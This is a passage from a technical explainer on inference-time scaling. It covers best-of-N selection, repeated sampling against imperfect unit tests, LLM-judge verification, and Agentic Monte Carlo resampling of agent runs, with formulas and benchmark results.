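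Since K is about log N for best-of-N, the formula implies that N should grow at most in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that, more samples bring no further gain and may do harm. If K is large enough not to be the limit, going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

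## Repeated sampling against imperfect tests

Best-of-N always returns its top-ranked candidate, even if the whole batch is bad. Repeated sampling instead draws candidates one at a time and stops at the first one that a yes-or-no verifier accepts. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check its outputs against the expected ones. The number of draws has no fixed limit, and coverage keeps growing with it, so a cheap model might seem able to match an expensive one given enough attempts.

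In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that repeated sampling is not a reliable way to get a correct program when the tests sometimes accept wrong ones. More samples make it more likely that some candidate passes, but they don't make the passing candidate more likely to be correct.

### The false-positive ceiling

Suppose that a model's attempts at one task are correct 20% of the time, wrong but accepted 10% of the time, and wrong and rejected the remaining 70%. The tests accept every correct answer. The first attempt ends the search with a correct answer with probability 0.2. The second takes place only if the tests rejected the first, so it adds 0.7 × 0.2, and the third adds 0.7² × 0.2. After N attempts the chance of having returned a correct answer is

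0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + … + 0.7^(N−1)) = (0.2 / 0.3) × (1 − 0.7^N).

The probability of returning a correct answer is 44% for N = 3 and 65% for N = 10. It never exceeds 67%, because one in three accepted answers on this task is wrong, regardless of which draw produced it. With a perfect verifier, the probability would be 89% for N = 10 and would approach 100% as N grows.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula,

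success after N draws = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a is the chance that a draw is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. The second factor is the chance that anything passes, and it approaches 1. The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and no number of draws changes it. If a stronger model solves the task in a single attempt 70% of the time, the weaker model in the example can't catch up with any budget.

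Reinforcement learning against the same tests has the same limit. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen et al., 2025) proves that, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the optimal policy of KL-regularised training becomes exactly the distribution of answers that repeated sampling returns as β goes to zero. In the example, the trained policy would pass the tests on every attempt and be right two times in three. The ceiling is therefore a reason to improve the tests, but not a reason to prefer training to search when both have to use the same ones.

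### How often accepted programs are wrong

Stroebl and colleagues measured the problem on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises that come with a few unit tests each. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. They used only the original tests as the verifier, then used the extended tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. They used at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+. After they removed tasks with inconsistent or broken tests, 150 tasks remained in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+.

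The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This relationship was nearly linear across several model families, including Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o. For many of the weaker models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so unlimited sampling couldn't match that attempt's accuracy. The estimates are less certain for the weakest models. Even with 1,000 attempts per task, Command Light produced no passing program on a substantial fraction of HumanEval+ tasks.

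Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. In one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote code that turned decimals into whole numbers, and the code passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The wrong programs that passed also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less well than the correct ones.

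The term "false-positive rate" can be confusing here because it has two meanings, and the two rates move in opposite directions as models improve. Stroebl and colleagues mostly mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls. Iyengar reanalysed the same samples and calculated the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model makes few mistakes, but they are often near misses that a short test suite doesn't catch. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, these acceptance rates mean that 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also derives that, when tests accept a fixed share of wrong answers, a less capable model has a larger share of wrong answers among those that pass.

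All these models are old, and the exercises are far easier than what agents do now. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer measurement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects that an agent has to fix by writing a patch. The top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025 had produced 11,041 patches that passed the benchmark's tests. When *SWE-ABS* ran stronger tests on these patches, 2,184 (20%) failed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

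In one of these tasks, the agent had to change how Django, a web framework, sends a password to a database program. The password must be text, and the reference solution converts it. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed anyway, because the original tests used only passwords that were already text.

Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two of them. In a manual check of 251 patches from an agent based on GPT-4, 12.75% were wrong but passed. In a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. An earlier effort to strengthen the tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches. The estimate depends on how hard someone looks for errors. These figures show that strong agents still get wrong code past ordinary tests. But they come from one submitted patch per agent and task, so they don't show how the error share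 changes when an agent keeps trying.

### The cost of a wrong answer

In Iyengar's formula, more sampling never hurts if a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, because success only rises towards the ceiling. With selection by a reward model, however, a large batch can lower the true reward. In programming, a wrong answer is often worse than no answer, since someone may deploy a program with a hidden bug.

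Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program a value of 1, no program 0, and a wrong program that was accepted a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They drew from 200 stored samples per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders and recorded the average value for every limit on the number of attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they treated computing as free. At high enough penalties, the best limit was zero. At low penalties, the best limit varied a lot, and was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B. The error share rose slowly with more attempts for the Code Llama and Command models but steeply for Llama 3.1 70B, and Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for this difference.

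On a single task with fixed probabilities, there is no reason to stop after five attempts. In the earlier example, each attempt has an expected gain of 0.2 and an expected loss of 0.1 times the cost, so every attempt is worth making if the cost is below 2 and none is if it is above 2. Stopping after a limited number of attempts makes sense only because the user faces a mix of easy and hard tasks and doesn't know which is which.

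Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with two types of task, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the model gets them right 87% of the time. Hard tasks make up the other 42%, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones, so they reject about 10% of attempts at easy tasks and 65% of attempts at hard ones. The tasks that remain after one rejection are therefore mostly hard. The table follows from these values.

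| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Chance that a program accepted now is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% |

The tests are equally strict on every attempt, but an acceptance on the fourth deserves less trust because three rejections are evidence that the task is hard, and on a hard task most of the programs that pass are wrong. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, an accepted program is worth using only when its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 1 this threshold is 50%, so the user should stop after two attempts. For c = 2 it is 67%, which justifies one attempt, and for c = 10 it is 91%, which justifies none. If wrong answers did no harm, unlimited sampling would raise the success rate from 56% to 72%.

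Even without knowing the exact numbers, an agent's owner can treat a long run of rejections as a reason to hand the task to a person or a stronger model, and to check a late success more carefully than an early one.

### Proof checkers

The argument applies only to verifiers that accept some wrong answers, and some verifiers never do. A proof checker, for example, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so any proof that passes is correct. Stroebl and colleagues call such a verifier an oracle. With an oracle, a and s in the formula are equal, so the ceiling is 100% on any task that the model can solve at all.

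An oracle can reject some correct answers without lowering the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach, which is still limited only by coverage. If the model is right 20% of the time and the checker accepts only half of its correct proofs, perhaps because the others exceed a time limit, the program needs ten samples on average instead of five.

With an imperfect verifier, rejecting correct answers does lower the ceiling. If the tests in the first example accepted only half of the correct programs and still accepted the same wrong ones, a would be 0.1 and s would be 0.2, and the ceiling would drop from 67% to 50%.

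### Better tests

Stronger tests raise the ceiling if they cut false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In the same example, tests that halve the false acceptances and keep every correct program raise the ceiling to 80%. Tests that halve both true and false acceptances leave it at 67% and double the number of draws needed to get an accepted program.

The second case is a real danger. To build their stronger suite, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests for code affected by the reference patch, then write deliberately wrong patches that passed, and then add tests to catch those. They inspected the new tests by hand and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required a peculiarity of the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests. Without those 53 tasks the suite still rejected 1,683 patches, so over-strict tests in those tasks can't explain most of the rejections.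 Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty tests, which is different from the share of valid patches that the suite rejects.

The benchmark's original tests can also be too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) identified tasks whose tests seemed to require something the issue never mentioned, loosened only that requirement, and reran failed patches from the top 30 submissions. Between 64% and 72% of the regraded patches then passed, although passing a looser test doesn't prove that a patch is right. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, has examples of both errors with a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, three patches did what the issue asked, but the tests rejected them because they stored some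 text in a different format from the reference solution. In another, the tests accepted a patch that left part of the requested change undone. With repaired tests, the first three patches passed and the fourth failed.

An agent's owner usually can't use Yu and colleagues' method because it requires a correct reference patch, which is what the agent is supposed to produce. A more practical approach is to learn checks from past outputs that a person or benchmark has marked right or wrong. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had an LLM write a few small Python checks, look at their mistakes on labelled outputs, and revise them over 20 rounds. They scored the checks by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. With GPT-5.4 writing the checks for outputs from GPT-4.1, F1 rose from 47 to 80 on LiveCodeBench,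 a coding benchmark, and from 30 to 85 on ComplexFuncBench, which tests multi-step tool calls. On a different model's outputs, the same tool-call checks scored about 50 both before and after the revisions. A user who switches models therefore has to test the checks again.

### Spending more on verification

If the verifier is itself an LLM, the user can use more compute for checking candidates as well as for sampling them. The simplest way is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. Iyengar tested this with eight LLM judges and stored answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from one judge call to nine cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised acceptance of correct ones. The average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. On the competition problems of MATH-500, nine calls brought no benefit. A third of the wrong answers there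 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting confirmed those mistakes.

Scaling the verifier can raise the ceiling on repeated sampling, but so far the verifier's own performance has also plateaued. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a checker that splits a solution into progressively smaller parts, looks for errors in each, and puts every suspected error to 16 validation votes. The checker caught more wrong solutions as the splitting became finer, but the improvement then levelled off.

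Many LLM verifiers return a score, so the user can choose how strict to be. A higher threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that the limit on accuracy depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates at the strictest thresholds. If correct answers pass eight times as often as wrong ones there, the limit is 67% for a model that is right 20% of the time, as in the first example. If some correct answers score above every wrong one, the limit is 100%. Ranking the candidates by the same scores and choosing the best one (best-of-N) reaches the same limit.

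A trial with only a few samples can't show where the limit is, because it mostly reflects how the verifier treats ordinary answers, while the limit depends on the few answers with the highest scores. On one school mathematics question, Dorner and colleagues found that several verifiers performed almost identically up to three samples and then diverged widely.

The right threshold also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar examined stored runs of a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, with an LLM estimating the chance that each patch was correct. With a single run per issue, rejecting patches below 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected patches were correct and there were no others to submit instead. Iyengar's proposed planning method, which estimates the verifier's errors from a small labelled sample, used no threshold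 for one run, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

### A judge that agrees overall and chooses badly

Before relying on an LLM judge, developers often check how well its scores correlate with human or other trusted ratings. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this check can mislead. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, which many teams would accept. Yet choosing the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given, a percentage Landesberg calls recovery.

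For example, suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the judge scores both 90. Two answers to a hard prompt have qualities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge scores both 30. The correlation over the four answers is 0.99, but the scores don't help choose between the two answers to either prompt. The correlation comes entirely from the difference between the prompts, while selection only compares answers to the same prompt.

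In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference ratings and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the correlation between the scores and the ratings to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Across five other judges, order-preserving recalibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but didn't improve recovery.

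Those five judges scored a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Better judges make better choices, so the failure is a matter of degree. The reference ratings are themselves a proxy for quality, and newer judges may outperform all those in the table.

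Asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduces the ties. On 7,000 pairs, this raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer that was easy to spot. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, in which the judge compared every pair and Landesberg counted the tokens.

Most of these answers came from different models or different system prompts, whereas the user of a black-box agent usually draws all candidates from one model with one prompt. Landesberg tried that arrangement on only 24 prompts, too few to settle much. The overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2%. The problem is milder in Iyengar's larger comparison, which uses coding-agent data. The LLM verifier scored a correct patch above a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different issues, and 75%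 of the time when both addressed the same issue.

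## Agentic Monte Carlo: copying promising runs and dropping weak ones

Best-of-N and repeated sampling evaluate an attempt only after it finishes. If a shopping agent meant to buy hiking boots spends six of its ten steps looking at sandals, the program still runs the other four. Agentic Monte Carlo (AMC), which Hwang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, runs several attempts in parallel, ends some of the weak ones partway and replaces them with copies of stronger ones.

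AMC is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which statisticians developed to track a changing system from a series of observations. A program keeps a set of candidates, called particles. It moves each one forward, gives it a weight, and draws a new set from them in proportion to the weights. In AMC, each particle is an unfinished run, and the weights come from a small value model trained on the agent's earlier runs.

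### The procedure

1. The fixed agent attempts a set of practice tasks, and the program records its runs and their rewards.
2. The user trains a small open-weight model on these records to predict, from any point in a run, how much reward is still to come.
3. For a new task, the program starts N runs in parallel, each with weight 1/N.
4. At a step chosen in advance, the program computes the weight of every run and draws N runs at random in proportion to the weights. It may draw the same run several times, in which case it makes that many copies. A run that it doesn't draw ends there.
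5. The program resets all weights to 1/N and lets the runs continue. Copies of the same run soon diverge, because the agent samples its actions.
6. When all runs have finished, the program returns one of them.

The target is the policy π* from the discussion of best-of-N, which multiplies the base policy's probability of each run by exp(reward/β). A partial run's weight should therefore be the ratio between its probability under π* and its probability under the base policy. That ratio depends on rewards the agent hasn't earned yet, which the soft value function summarises:

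V(s_t) = log E[ exp( (r(s_t) + r(s_(t+1)) + … + r(s_T)) / β ) ].

Here s_t is the state at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over all the ways in which the base policy might continue from s_t. The function is "soft" because the exponential gives good continuations more influence than they have in an ordinary average. The weight then changes at each step by the rule

w_t = w_(t−1) exp( V(s_t) − V(s_(t−1)) + r(s_(t−1))/β ).

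A run's weight increases when a step improves its prospects. The last term is needed because V(s_(t−1)) includes the reward at step t−1 and V(s_t) doesn't. Without that term, a run would be penalised for collecting a reward.

When the program multiplies these updates together, the values at intermediate steps cancel, leaving exp(R/β + V(s_t) − V(s_0)), where R is the total reward earned so far. All runs of a task start from the same state, so V(s_0) doesn't affect their relative weights. The value model therefore has to run only at the resampling steps, so it uses little compute compared with the agent.

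As N grows, the weighted set of runs approaches a sample from π*. Hwang and colleagues used 15 runs in most of their experiments.

### Training the value model

The exact soft value is hard to learn because it averages over many possible continuations, and a recorded run contains only one. Hwang and colleagues used a simpler target: their model predicts the sum of the later rewards in the recorded run, and the program adds the reward already visible at the current step. A model trained this way with squared error learns the average future reward, so it loses the extra influence that the exponential gives to good continuations.

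At β = 1, which Hwang and colleagues used, the simplification changes the weights little. Suppose a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two states have success chances of 0.6 and 0.1. Their exact soft values are 0.71 and 0.16, and the simplified values are 0.60 and 0.10. The difference between the states, which determines their relative weights, is 0.55 with the exact values and 0.50 with the simplified ones. The simplification would matter much more with a small β. At β = 0.1, the exact weights of the two states differ by a factor of 6, but dividing the learned averages by β gives a factor of 148, and nearly all the copies would come from one run.

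The choice of training runs introduces another bias. The agent attempted each practice task three times (eight times for TextCraft, a crafting game), and Hwang and colleagues kept only the run with the highest reward. If the agent solves a task on 20% of its attempts, the best of three attempts succeeds 49% of the time and the best of eight 83%. The value model therefore tends to overestimate ordinary runs. Hwang and colleagues treat this as a crude substitute for the missing exponential. On a set of simulated science experiments, with Llama 3.1 8B as the agent, the simplified target scored 0.347 and a closer approximation that used three runs per task scored 0.332, a difference within the margin of error.

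Training the value models is modest in scale. Hwang and colleagues kept about 1,400 runs (14,000 steps) for WebShop and 1,100 runs (22,000 steps) for the science tasks. TextCraft had only 44 practice tasks and 880 steps. The value models were Llama models with 8 or 11 billion parameters, and each took two to three hours to train on a workstation with two graphics cards. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did almost as well.

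### Three runs, one resampling step

Suppose a program has three runs in progress with β = 1, and their chances of success at the resampling step are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. With exact soft values, a run's weight is proportional to 1 + (e − 1)p, where p is its chance of success. The strong run gets a weight of 2.03 and each weak run gets 1.17. After normalising, the weights are 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27.

The program now makes three independent draws with these probabilities. This raises the expected average success chance of the runs from 0.27 to 0.46 × 0.6 + 0.54 × 0.1 ≈ 0.33. But there is a chance of 0.54³, or about 16%, that all three draws miss the strong run, leaving only copies of weak runs.

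Often a user needs only one success. Without resampling, the chance that at least one of the three runs succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 68%. With resampling it is 1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%, so the benefit of extra copies of the strong run slightly outweighs the risk of losing it. Hwang and colleagues proved that, with a perfect value function, resampling raises the average reward whenever the runs have different success chances, but they point out that it doesn't always raise the maximum. If one of two runs is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail, best-of-2 always succeeds, but resampling loses the good run 7% of the time.

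Most of this risk comes from drawing each copy independently, as Hwang and colleagues did. In systematic resampling, a single random number determines all the draws, and each run gets its expected number of copies rounded up or down, so a run of above-average weight never disappears. The strong run in the first example has an expected 1.39 copies, so it always gets one or two. The average chance is still 0.33, but the chance of at least one success rises to 75%.

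### Earlier particle methods

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied the same mathematics to text, with a partial sentence as the particle and a token as the step. Their learned "twist" function ψ plays the role of exp(V), and the weight changes at each token by

(p₀/q) × (ψ_t / ψ_(t−1)),

where p₀ is the base model's probability for the token and q is its probability under the distribution from which the program drew it. If the program draws from the base model itself, p₀/q is 1 and the weights need no token probabilities. This is the form that AMC uses, with whole agent actions in place of tokens. But it may take many particles, so Zhao and colleagues also derived a more efficient version, which multiplies the probability of every possible next token by its twist before drawing. That version needs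 the full list of next-token probabilities and can't run through an API that returns only text.

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, resampled partial solutions to mathematics problems. They took their weights from a ready-made process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution so far, so they didn't need to train a value function. On MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B got 50% right with one answer per problem. With a budget of 64 generations, it got 59% with best-of-N and 74% with resampling. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger mathematics model, got 80%, 83% and 87%. The method needs no token probabilities. However, a reward model trained on mathematical reasoning is little help in judging whether a page of search results will lead to the right product, so Hwang and colleagues trained their own.

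The closest forerunner for agents is *Fleet of Agents* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2024). Several agents act independently for a few steps, and the program then resamples them using a value function that needs no training. On WebShop, the values come from prompting an LLM for scores. The program can also send agents back to states they visited earlier, with a discount that favours recent ones. This method too needs only sampled text, and Potamitis and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 50 WebShop tasks, it averaged 75.6 out of 100 with GPT-3.5 and cost $1.68, while the tree-search method LATS averaged 66.1 and cost $232.

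Hwang and colleagues tried the Fleet of Agents scoring prompt in their own resampling procedure, without the return to earlier states. With Llama 3.2 11B as the WebShop agent, this combination scored 0.580 (standard error 0.016), compared with 0.562 (0.012) for best-of-15 and 0.625 (0.009) for AMC. The result supports training the value function, but it isn't a test of the complete Fleet of Agents method.

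### Scores on three benchmarks

Hwang and colleagues tested AMC on WebShop, SciWorld and TextCraft. SciWorld sets elementary science tasks in a text-based simulator and gives points for completing the stages of an experiment. In TextCraft, the agent must craft an item using a list of recipes and earns a reward of 1 only if it succeeds. The "untrained prompt" column gives results for the same resampling procedure with values from an LLM that was prompted for a score but not trained to give one. Each figure is the mean of three trials, with its standard error.

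| Benchmark | Agent | Single run | Best-of-15 | Untrained prompt | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 ± 0.026 | 0.403 ± 0.016 | 0.418 ± 0.014 | 0.488 ± 0.020 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 ± 0.017 | 0.519 ± 0.013 | 0.522 ± 0.008 | 0.543 ± 0.009 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 ± 0.023 | 0.616 ± 0.020 | 0.640 ± 0.022 | 0.673 ± 0.009 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 ± 0.049 | 0.533 ± 0.026 | 0.506 ± 0.041 | 0.597 ± 0.023 |
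| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 ± 0.055 | 0.728 ± 0.010 | 0.765 ± 0.025 | 0.852 ± 0.020 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 ± 0.012 | 0.889 ± 0.000 | 0.815 ± 0.026 | 0.790 ± 0.021 |

Most of the improvement over a single run comes from drawing 15 runs and keeping the best. In the five rows where AMC beat best-of-15, best-of-15 raised the score by 0.29 to 0.44, and AMC added another 0.02 to 0.12. The added gain is clear for GPT-4.1-mini but less so for GPT-5.1, which gained 0.024 on WebShop (standard error of the difference about 0.016) and 0.064 on SciWorld (about 0.035). Resampling with the untrained prompt gave little or no gain over best-of-15, so where AMC helped, most of that added gain came from training the value model.

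With open Llama models as agents, 15 AMC runs generally did as well as 20 best-of-N runs.

OpenAI has since released newer models than GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1. Hwang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 without its built-in reasoning, which may be one reason it did worse on SciWorld than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to how well current agents perform. The comparison between methods is more useful, although the size of the gain depends on how good the agent already is.

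Two smaller tests, in which agents answered questions with a weather tool and a film database, left little room for improvement. On the weather questions, GPT-5.1 scored 55% with both a single run and best-of-15, and 58% with AMC. On the film questions, it scored 88% with best-of-15 and 90% with AMC. GPT-4.1-mini gained less than two points on the weather questions and nothing on the film questions.

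### Why GPT-5.1 did worse on TextCraft

On TextCraft, GPT-5.1 scored 0.790 with AMC and 0.889 with best-of-15, a difference of more than four standard errors. Nearly all the TextCraft scores are consistent with a test of 27 tasks. If the test was that size, best-of-15 solved 24 tasks in every trial, and AMC solved about 21.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 was already too good at these tasks. Its runs were short and confident, so the value model was trained on few different situations and then dropped some runs that would have succeeded. In one pair of TextCraft runs in the paper, the value model scored a run that later succeeded at 0.275 and one that failed at 0.191. At β = 1, this difference gives the better run only 9% more copies on average.

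The untrained prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's score, to 0.815, which suggests that resampling itself caused part of the drop. If a program makes 15 independent draws from 15 equally weighted runs, each run has a (14/15)^15 ≈ 36% chance of disappearing, so about five are lost and replaced by copies of the others. Suppose only one run on a hard task is heading for success, and the value model scores all 15 equally. Best-of-15 would find that run, but AMC would lose it 36% of the time. Even with a perfect value function, AMC would lose it 7% of the time at β = 1, because a certain success then has only e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a certain failure. A few such tasks could explain the lower score.

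Resampling can also lose good runs when the weights are too uneven. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found this on mathematics problems. Process reward models scored early steps higher than the eventual success rate justified, so copies of a few partial solutions filled the whole set. To prevent this, they flattened the weights whenever they became too concentrated early in the search, and used systematic resampling. On 128 MATH500 problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, best-of-N scored 58%, ordinary resampling 60% and the modified version 66%. With so few problems, the six-point gain over ordinary resampling is only suggestive. AMC's weights are already fairly flat at β = 1, so systematic resampling is the more promising of the two changes for AMC.

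### When to resample

Resampling too early gives the value model little information for scoring runs, and resampling too late leaves the copies too few steps to benefit from their better position. Hwang and colleagues compared several schedules for each benchmark, using five runs per task. They chose step 6 of 10 for WebShop, steps 4 and 12 of 20 for SciWorld, and step 4 of 20 for TextCraft. On TextCraft, resampling at four steps did worse than resampling at one or two.

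In one WebShop run, the agent had to find a box of birthday truffles for less than $60. At step 6 it was looking at a suitable product, and the value model scored this state 0.6. The agent then chose the right style and bought the truffles at step 9. In another run of the same task, the agent was back at the search page by step 6. The value model scored that state 0.1, and the run ended without a purchase.

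A common alternative to a fixed schedule is to resample whenever the weights become uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. It equals N, the number of runs, if all runs have the same weight, and 1 if a single run has all the weight. On WebShop, with five runs and Llama 3.2 11B as the agent, the fixed schedule scored 0.454 and plain best-of-5 scored 0.385. Resampling whenever the effective sample size fell below 10%, 50% or 90% of N scored 0.387, 0.402 and 0.435, respectively. The methods ranked in the same order on SciWorld.

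The flat weights can explain why the lower thresholds did poorly. If predicted values lie between 0 and 1 and β = 1, no run has more than e times the weight of another, and the effective sample size can't fall below 79% of N. A threshold of 10% or 50% would then never trigger resampling on WebShop, and the method would be the same as best-of-5. The scores at both thresholds are within the margin of error of the best-of-5 result.

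The fixed schedule performed best, but each new kind of task needs its own, and finding one takes further runs with known rewards. The accuracy a value model needs also depends on the length of the task. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) proved that computation can grow exponentially with the number of steps T unless the Bellman error is small. This error measures how far the value at one step disagrees with the average value at the next, and an error of order 1/T is enough to make the growth polynomial. An error of 10% per step compounds to a factor of 2.6 over ten steps and 6.7 over twenty. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), letting the search backtrack can reduce this amplification, but AMC can't return to a run it has dropped.

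### Training on another model's runs

Collecting practice runs from a paid API can be expensive, so Hwang and colleagues tried using an open Llama model as a surrogate policy. The Llama model produced the practice runs, and the resulting value model then guided GPT-4.1-mini.

| Benchmark | Best-of-15 | AMC, practice runs from Llama | AMC, practice runs from GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.403 ± 0.016 | 0.467 ± 0.028 | 0.488 ± 0.020 |
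| SciWorld | 0.616 ± 0.020 | 0.645 ± 0.023 | 0.673 ± 0.009 |
| TextCraft | 0.728 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.025 | 0.852 ± 0.020 |

The surrogate kept between half and three quarters of AMC's gain over best-of-15, though on SciWorld that gain is no larger than its standard error. Some loss is expected, because a value function describes how a particular policy will continue from a state. For example, GPT-4.1-mini may usually find the right product from a page where Llama usually gets lost. But a page of unsuitable products is a bad sign for any agent, and this part of the value model carries over. For the same reason, an owner who upgrades to a newer closed model may be able to keep an old value model for a while.

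AMC can also make a cheaper model competitive. On WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini with AMC scored 0.488 at a token cost of $0.14, while GPT-5.1 with best-of-15 scored 0.519 at $0.39. On SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini with AMC scored 0.673 at a third of the cost of GPT-5.1 with best-of-15, which scored 0.533. Most of that lead did not come from the value model, because GPT-4.1-mini was already ahead when both models used plain best-of-15.

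### Copying a run in progress

Best-of-15 needs 15 fresh copies of the environment at the start. AMC also has to copy an environment mid-run, including everything the agent has done in it. The conversation with the model is easy to duplicate through an API. Simulators such as WebShop are also easy to copy, because a program can save the state or replay the recorded searches and clicks.

Runs in real environments are often harder to copy. Repeating clicks on a live shop may lead to a different page if the stock or prices have changed, and repeating a payment or an email has real consequences. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) notes that many agents work in environments whose intermediate states cannot be saved. There, AMC can still weight runs, but it can't replace a weak run with a copy of a strong one.

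One way around this is to copy simulated runs. In *NeSyFS* (2026), each particle is a simulated future, and an LLM judges whether each simulated step made progress towards the goal. After several rounds of resampling, the program picks one surviving particle at random and carries out only its first action in the real environment. This avoids copying the real environment, but an inaccurate simulation can lead to a bad plan.

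### Choosing the final run

All the scores in the benchmark table depend on knowing the true reward at the end. For both best-of-15 and AMC, Hwang and colleagues kept the run with the highest reward from the environment. On a right-or-wrong benchmark such as TextCraft, their best-of-15 score is therefore pass@15, the result of selection with a perfect verifier. The program also uses any reward the environment gives during the run when it computes the weights.

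This is realistic for some tasks, such as TextCraft, where the agent can see whether it has made the item. But the user could then use repeated sampling, which for GPT-5.1 would reach the best-of-15 score with fewer runs on average and without a value model. WebShop calculates its reward by comparing the purchase with a target product that the agent never sees, and a real shop provides no such score.

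If the reward isn't available, Hwang and colleagues suggest returning the run with the largest final weight. The value model then acts as the verifier, so its errors affect the final choice as well as the resampling. They report no scores for this variant. As a rough guide, in Landesberg's experiment on chat answers, selection by Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 48% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. At that rate, best-of-15 would raise GPT-4.1-mini's WebShop score from 0.113 to about 0.25, compared with 0.403 under perfect selection. Comparing AMC with best-of-15 is still fair, since both had access to the reward, but the gap between either method and a single run would probably be much smaller in a real shop.

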